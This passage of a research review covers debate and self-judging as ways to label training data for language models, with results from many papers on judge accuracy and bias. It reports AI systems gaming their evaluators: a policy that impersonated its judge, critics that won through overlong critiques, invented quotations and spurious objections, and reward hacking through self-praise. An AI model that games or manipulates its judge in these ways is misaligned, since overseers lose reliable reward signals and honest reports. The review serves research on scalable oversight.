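| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 7.4 → 28.8 | 18.8 → 41.0 |

For Llama-3B on MATH, raising the token limit from 256 to 512 helped more than training did. The untrained model scored 60.8 percent with 512 tokens, while the trained one scored 53.2 percent with 256. At the higher limit, the gain from training shrank from 21.2 to 6.4 points, and on GSM8K it disappeared. Qwen-2B kept most or all of its gains.

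The researchers ran further tests without quantisation and with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no response reached. Qwen-2B still rose from 50.8 to 75.5 percent on GSM8K and from 48.2 to 54.4 percent on MATH, and Llama-3B rose from 45.1 to 60.9 percent on MathQA. Gains were similar when the models were quantised but had no effective token limit. The trained models' responses were also 22 to 36 percent shorter than the original models'. These results are the best evidence that MACA improves more than the ability to finish a response within the limit. Samanta and colleagues expect larger gains from training on full-length debates, since their models had learned only from short ones.

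They also tried to separate the causes of the improvement, and attributed 69 to 100 percent of it to better reasoning. For Qwen-2B on MATH, they attributed none of the gain to finishing more responses. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which a longer response limit alone raised the untrained model from 10.4 to 32.8 percent.

Formatting errors also inflated Qwen-2B's measured gain on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model often wrote its answer in a plain sentence instead of the required box, and the grading program marked it wrong. Its score rose by 59.6 points after training, but by only 21.4 once the researchers allowed for these errors.

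None of these checks included Llama-8B. They make it likely that some of its rise from 22.93 to 46.00 percent on MATH came from better reasoning, but they can't show how much.

### Debates with stronger teachers

Debates can also train a model on other models' knowledge. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) had Mistral-7B debate GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, the researchers checked every answer against the dataset's correct answer. Models that were wrong reflected on their mistakes and received feedback from those that were right.

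Mistral-7B first trained on the correct responses, then trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. The prompt included the previous round's answers and feedback. Much of the reasoning came from the stronger models and the labels came from ground truth, so this is distillation, the transfer of skill from stronger models to a weaker one. It doesn't test whether a model can improve by training on its own labels.

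The student's average accuracy on MATH and three multiple-choice science subjects rose from 24.0 to 38.2 percent. A student that learned from the best single teacher, without debate, reached 35.2 percent. Most of the gain came from imitating correct responses, which alone raised accuracy to 36.0 percent. DPO added the last 2.2 points to the average but lowered the MATH score from 17.6 to 17.3 percent.

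## Labels from debates decided by a judge

When copies of a model settle a debate by vote, a mistake that most of them share becomes the label. Judged debate leaves the decision to a separate judge and rewards each debater for exposing faults in the other's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions on which people can't tell a good answer from a bad one without help. They described this game:

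1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The debaters take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training makes each debater more likely to win. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

Only training requires the debate. Afterwards, the model can answer questions without an opponent or a judge.

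### Why true answers should win

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A false answer has a flaw that an opponent can find and explain.
2. The opponent wins by exposing the flaw, so training rewards looking for it.
3. The judge recognises the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

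If all three hold, a debater that gives a false answer loses to a capable opponent, and training should push both debaters towards true answers. Training also has to produce debaters skilled enough to find the flaws. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, would produce such debaters, as it had produced strong Go players.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments about beaches, prices and weather. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows only one path through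 it. If both debaters are strong, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how many more questions a judge could decide with the help of debate. They replaced the judge with an algorithm $H$ whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question $q$. The table shows which questions $H$ can settle as the debaters give it more to read.

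| What the judge reads | Condition for answering yes | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question | $H(q)$ | P |
| One argument | $\exists x.\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| An argument and a reply | $\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Polynomially many alternating statements | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

In the third row, the answer is yes if some argument $x$ convinces the judge no matter what the opponent replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

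For example, suppose one debater gives a false count of the primes below a million, along with a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

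Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes, so it gives no evidence that real judges recognise flaws.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. Its accuracy with chosen pixels fell to 74.4 percent when the debater arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to commit to one in advance. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, which makes this kind of debate easier to judge than an argument in words.

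### Persuasive falsehoods and arguments too long to check

The premise about the judge is the easiest to doubt. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a judge may reject a sound objection to a familiar falsehood. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and avoiding questions on which judges are unreliable. Most of these remedies require an independent way to tell when a judge is right. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, but would do harm otherwise.

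A debater might also win through persuasive language. An equally skilled opponent would gain by exposing this, but could also use persuasive language itself, including to attack a correct answer. The zero-sum reward encourages any objection that convinces the judge, true or false, so the case for debate still depends on true objections being easier to defend than false ones.

Some arguments are too long for the judge to read, such as a proof with thousands of pages. In OpenAI's explanation, the debaters can then narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler claims until they reach one the judge can check directly. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it could show that the question was too hard to settle.

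Narrowing works only if the honest debater knows where the error is. Critics of debate worry about obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but very hard to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two theoretical responses by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, keeps the honest debater's work manageable and ensures that a dishonest debater gains no advantage from having vastly more computation. Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, aims to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments specifically. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, tested prover-estimator debate by training language models with reinforcement learning. Guan and Hou describe the work as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

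Debate also has difficulty with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. A debater can win by refuting one point, even if the others would still support the conclusion. Irving and colleagues proposed making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They acknowledged that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

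### Training debaters with DPO

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a variant of DPO to train debaters. The debaters argued over difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. They could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, whereas in the original debate proposal, debaters choose which answer to defend.

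The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 8B model that had first been trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone advocate 72 percent of the time, even though the advocate defended the wrong answer in half the cases. The judge was not trained on the new debaters' transcripts.

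#### From the judge's confidence to a preference

Each debater made two speeches. Whenever the debater being trained had a turn, the researchers sampled two versions of its speech and continued the debate from both. This produced one preference pair of first speeches and two pairs of second speeches. The reward for a second speech was the judge's confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate. The reward for a first speech was the average of that confidence over the two endings that followed it. With three pairs for each side of 1,252 questions, each of the two rounds produced 7,512 new pairs. In the second round, the researchers started again from the model they had before DPO and trained it on the pairs from both rounds.

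Ordinary DPO would record only which speech had the higher reward. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference by turning it into a probability:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[\,r(y_0) - r(y_1)\,]\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a speech and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, set to 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 80 percent confident and the other 60 percent, the label is $\sigma(1.4) = 0.80$. With confidences of 52 and 50 percent, it is only 0.53.

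Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this label and the policy's own preference $P_\theta$, which comes from the difference in implicit rewards:

$$-P\log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$$

Setting $P$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, which always widens the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. With $P = 0.80$, the loss is lowest when that gap is 1.4, so training does not push it further. A near-tie therefore has little effect on the policy. The researchers also added a small term that favors giving the better speech more probability.

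They tried several ways of turning confidence into a reward. Debaters trained with rewards based on the logit and the logarithm of the confidence beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 71 and 67 percent of debates, respectively. Using the confidence itself worked slightly better than either. Bai and colleagues had also found that graded labels worked better than all-or-nothing ones.

#### Debate compared with one-sided advice

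To find out what the opponent contributes, Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The table gives the judge's accuracy on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer, which is right half the time | 68% |
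| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate judgements that are then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with each side able to respond to the other | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy came from showing the judge both sides. Letting the debaters respond to each other added only two points, and debates with one speech per debater were just as accurate as debates with two. Irving and colleagues had expected much of debate's benefit to come from refutation.

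As training made the debaters better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, while better consultants produced no such improvement. The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than they had before DPO. The trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters much as the training judge did, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned more tricks specific to the training judge than the debaters had.

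These preference pairs train a model to debate but do not teach it which answer to give. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, and for half the pairs that answer is wrong. To train a model to answer, one would also have to label the answers themselves using the judge's verdicts. The 77 percent figure indicates how accurate such labels might be on these questions, but Arnesen and colleagues did not train on them. Because the judge could not read the story, the debaters also had an obvious way to help it, by supplying evidence it lacked.

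### When a critic makes the labels more accurate

Elasky and colleagues tested debate in a setting closer to self-labelling, in which the judge can see the whole problem. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic states whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. They mainly compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic.

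They measured label accuracy with macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, that judge is right about 60.8 percent of them, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 percent.

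A critic raised macro-F1 in three of five pairings of debater and judge:

- Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B on 976 programming problems, by 14.0 points. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain was 7.3 points.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, by 14.0 points.
- Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the same puzzles, by 15.7 points.

It had no measurable effect in the other two, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, both on programming problems.

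In the three pairings that improved, the critic helped mainly by making the judge approve fewer wrong solutions. The judge's rate of false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its rate of rejecting correct solutions barely changed. False approvals are particularly harmful in training because they reward the policy for its mistakes.

#### Two conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings and only three improved. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In those three pairings, the judge did its own checking in 78 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, depending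 on the pairing and the format. Adding a critic reduced that share from 82 to 31 percent for gpt-oss-20B and from 67 to 53 percent for Qwen3-4B.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether each matters separately. The three successful pairings also used the more capable models, so Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis.

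Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judge did as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening statement as after a full debate, and gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that a second speech added nothing. More computation does not seem to explain the critic's effect, since a second consultant did not close the gap on programming problems. Neither result shows how rebuttals or critics affect a policy during training.

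#### Comparison with a judge working alone

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), an expanded version of the work, added three pairings on mathematics and reported gains from debate in five of the eight pairings. These gains are relative to a consultant that argues for its own solution, but a self-labelling loop normally shows the judge only the solution. The table compares macro-F1, in percent, for debate, consultancy and the solution alone.

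| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | With consultant | With critic (full debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
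| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than the judge alone. The consultant's arguments had led the judge to approve wrong solutions, and the critic only offset this effect. Debate gave large gains over the judge alone in three of the eight pairings and a smaller gain in a fourth.

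One reader objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 simply because its verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. On that measure, debate still beat consultancy by 13 to 14 points in the three cases originally counted as successes.

For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic is probably wrong more often on hard problems, which would lower the judge's score anyway. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's verdict, even when told to check it. Their figures on how often judges checked claims don't rule this out, because they came only from correct verdicts. If the judge mostly copies the critic, the labels can be no more accurate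 than the critic.

### Training a policy on the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a policy by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using labels from debates decided by a judge. They chose competition-style mathematics problems with known answers so that they could measure accuracy, but did not use the answers in training.

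The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both the solver and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed frozen throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems. The policy began slightly below that but soon overtook it.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. About half of each training batch was used to train the solver and half to train the critic.

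The solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent with debate, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge read solutions without a critic and 77.3 percent when ground truth provided the reward. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the lone judge and ground truth. The comparison between debate and the lone judge is based on four debate runs with different settings and three runs with the lone judge. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was really higher than the lone judge's, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

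Debate made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Accuracy then fell with the lone judge as training continued and the policy learned to exploit the judge, but it stayed near its highest level with debate.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for longer in debate. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. Accuracy could hide a decline, since a judge that approves everything becomes more accurate as the solver improves. The coefficient fell steadily for the lone judge but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

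Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak. With the lone judge, the solver also learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, which did not happen in debate.

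#### Keeping the critic in check

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Once the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, its verdicts are no longer useful for training the solver.

Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for going over. This kept the game balanced, with similar results at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

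One prompt told the critic to be honest, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, and it began to complain about small ambiguities in the problem's wording. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution produced the same behaviour. The zero-sum reward determined how the critic behaved, and it gives the critic nothing for admitting that the solver is right.

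A further experiment tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. The researchers trained only the critic, with rewards based on the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it made only slow progress when it had to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict. This suggests that a judge may not always recognise a flaw when someone points it out. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change.

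#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Rebuttals helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its responses to under 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. This judge became unreliable quickly when it worked alone and more slowly with a critic. It did best when the solver could also reply to the critique. The policy then reached almost the same accuracy as with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

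The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and the solver answered in the same style. Still, the exchange seemed to make the judge focus more on the mathematics. With the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal did not help, which is closer to what Elasky and colleagues found.

### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. In those experiments, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to defeat it with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge worsened as training continued. Accuracy can rise despite this because reinforcement learning often compares several solutions to the same problem, and a judge that has become too harsh may still score the correct ones higher.

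Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the difference. The policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and the solutions were easy to judge, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic with few real errors to find may have more to gain from inventing them. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a policy that still had much to learn.

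In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the critic's role without training any models. They imitated the pressure of training with best-of-N selection, which samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For each of 28 programming, formal-proof and puzzle problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique.

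The method can select the solver's and the critic's responses separately. Suppose the judge scores one solution at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after three different critiques, and another at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. If the critic picks a critique at random, the first solution has the higher average score, 0.70 against 0.63. If the critic always picks the most damaging one, the second solution scores higher, 0.6 against 0.3. Training a critic should have a similar effect, because the solver's solutions then have to withstand the strongest objections.

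On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not improve accuracy further on average. An untrained critic seemed to provide nearly all the benefit.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their early runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Both results could hold if a fixed critic is good enough at first but fails once the solver learns to get past it. Best-of-N selection only chooses among responses the model already produces, and it can't teach the model a trick that works across many problems. Arcadia Alignment's team also calls its result on critic training inconclusive, because the random error grew with stronger selection.

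In these experiments, rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs. On the proofs, letting the solver think for longer worked better than adding a debate.

### From a separate judge to self-judged DPO

A debate could supply labels for DPO directly. The policy would write several answers to each question, a judge would score each one after hearing a critic, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would form a preference pair. None of the experiments above did this. Kenton and colleagues came closest, but they used reinforcement learning and a frozen judge separate from the policy. The claim that debate would also protect self-judged DPO is therefore an inference.

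The benefit may carry over to iterative DPO, since DPO with frequently refreshed samples has performed about as well as GRPO. But in Kenton and colleagues' method, the solver and critic adapt to each other with every batch. Iterative DPO samples less often, so the critic would stay fixed for much of each round while the solver trained against it.

How the judge forms its preferences may also matter. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions, without a critic, and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it exploited separate scores. This preliminary test suggests that a DPO loop might do better to score each answer separately and then form the pairs.

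If one model plays every role, training the critic to win would also change the judge, perhaps making it easier for that critic to persuade. The critic may also be no better than the judge at spotting errors, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better. In their experiments, the critic was always a stronger or newer model than the judge. A critic that is the same model as the judge might still gain an advantage from a different prompt or more time to reason.

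## What it means for a self-generated label to be reliable

Kenton and colleagues could measure how often their judge was right because their mathematics problems had known answers. Most self-labelling loops have no such check, so researchers look for other signs that the labels are good, such as the judge giving the same verdict twice, two scoring methods agreeing, or the judge being confident. Wrong labels can also show all of these signs.

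### Accuracy, repeatability, agreement and calibration

Accuracy matters most for training. It means agreement with ground truth or human rankings, averaged over a set of pairs, so it depends on which pairs are included. If the longer answer is better in 80 percent of the test pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer is 80 percent accurate without assessing quality. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that choosing a judge only by how well it matches human preferences can hide such biases.

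Repeatability is the chance that a judge gives the same verdict when sampled again. Averaging several scores, as Yuan and colleagues did, evens out differences between samples but can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time. For example, a judge that always treats 91 as prime will reject the correct factorisation, 7 × 13, in every sample.

Scores can also repeat because the judge barely distinguishes between answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models rated items from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81 percent of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. A judge that uses so few scores could repeat most of them even if it ignored what it was rating.

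Agreement compares different ways of scoring the same answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B for three self-rewarding rounds and compared its written scores with its implicit reward. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 49.5, 50.3 and 52.5 percent of the time. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree on a share of pairs equal to

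$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Two methods that are each 70 percent accurate would agree on 58 percent of pairs if their errors were independent. Agreement of 50 percent means that at least one method is no better than guessing, unless the two tend to fail on different pairs. High agreement is harder to interpret, because if both methods favour long answers, they will agree on many pairs they both label wrongly.

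A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so when it is 80 percent confident, it is right 80 percent of the time. A judge that is 60 percent confident about every pair and right on 60 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which labels to trust. A poorly calibrated judge could still rank every pair correctly, with only 51 percent confidence in each. That low confidence wouldn't affect ordinary DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers. Calibration matters more when confidence sets the label's strength, as in *Constitutional AI*, or decides which pairs to keep.

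### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the better of two answers should win 90 percent of the time, and a judge flips 20 percent of the labels at random. The better answer still wins with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

In general, if $p$ is the correct probability and $\varepsilon$ the share of flipped labels, the observed probability $p'$ satisfies

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

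Random flips move the preference towards an even split, but they don't reverse it unless more than half the labels flip. For example, if 90% of labels favor one response before 20% are flipped at random, about 74% favor it afterwards. In DPO, the gap in implicit reward that best fits these labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Distinguishing the weaker preference from chance as clearly takes about 2.8 times as many labels, so random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed.

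We can compare that judge with one that always favours the longer answer. In the example below, the longer answer is better in 80 percent of pairs.

| Pairs | Accuracy with 20% random flips | Accuracy when the longer answer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Longer answer is better | 80% | 100% |
| Shorter answer is better | 80% | 0% |

Although the two judges have the same average accuracy, a policy trained on the first judge's labels learns to prefer better answers, though less strongly than it should, while one trained on the second judge's labels learns to write longer answers. Collecting more labels from the second judge only makes this pattern clearer. Because the longer answer wins every time, the DPO objective always favors a stronger preference for long answers over short ones, however strong that preference already is.

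Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. To isolate the effect of bias, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a separate judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise of the answer itself.

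Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

In the instruction-following runs, hacking began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. It began earlier for features that often accompanied successful answers at the start of training. If the same holds for natural biases, a preference for length could be especially easy to learn, since longer answers are often better. However, the bonus was larger and more consistent than most natural biases, and the experiment used online reinforcement learning rather than self-labelled DPO.

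### Position and length

Judges that compare two answers often favour the one in a particular position. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to choose between pairs of news summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 changed its choice in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 percent and Llama 2 in 89 percent.

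Random variation alone can't explain the last two figures. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability $q$ regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 50 percent. A higher rate means the order is influencing the judge.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to 9,312 judgements by open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. The judges picked a different winner when the two answers were swapped in 55.4 percent of pairs overall and in 78.8 percent for Gemma. They chose the first answer 77.8 percent of the time. These were compressed models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer judges.

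Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels a pure position bias but turns every pair whose verdict changes with the order into a tie. A DPO loop using these judges would have to drop more than half its pairs, including some where the judge had a real but weaker preference for one answer. Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem.

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may also be a better one. A fair test has to compare answers of equal quality or compare the judge's preference for length with people's. The answers that DICE chose were longer, for example, but some of that extra length may reflect better quality. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found length bias in three of the four judges studied but not in Skywork, a reward model. Zhou and colleagues think both the written judgement and the implicit reward favour longer answers, so they subtract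 a length penalty from each.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than equally good answers from another source. The two main explanations are that the judge recognises its own writing and that it favours familiar text, whoever wrote it.

#### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues tested the first explanation on summaries of 2,000 news articles. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 percent. Across the fine-tuned models, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

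Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so they couldn't control for real differences in quality.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. Some of this difference may have come from the choice of pairs, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and the rest may include many close calls on which any judge would often disagree with the vote.

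Wataoka and colleagues then examined perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not the model had written the answer. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for familiar text could look like self-preference. GPT-4's perplexities were not available, so they could not test whether familiarity explained its large self-preference bias.

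Awuni and colleagues found more evidence that judges prefer familiar text. None of their judges rated its own text, but judges' support for answers from their own model family was 6.7 percentage points higher than other judges' support for the same answers. A simpler method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. With answer quality held fixed, both families showed a bias of 7.6 points. Accounting for how probable each judge found the answers reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This is consistent with a preference for familiar text, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim it proves the cause.

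#### What remains after controlling for quality

On tasks with checkable answers, much self-preference is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. Models that reasoned at length before judging made this mistake less often.

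A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) adds a further control for this. It replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measures how often the judge chooses that one. How much more often the judge chooses its own wrong answer is a better estimate of self-preference.

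| Judge and task | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and XSUM is one of the two news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. The paper's abstract describes that percentage differently, so the results for individual models are more reliable. In those results, self-preference disappears for many judges but remains substantial for some large ones, although the two MMLU results come from fewer than 60 questions each.

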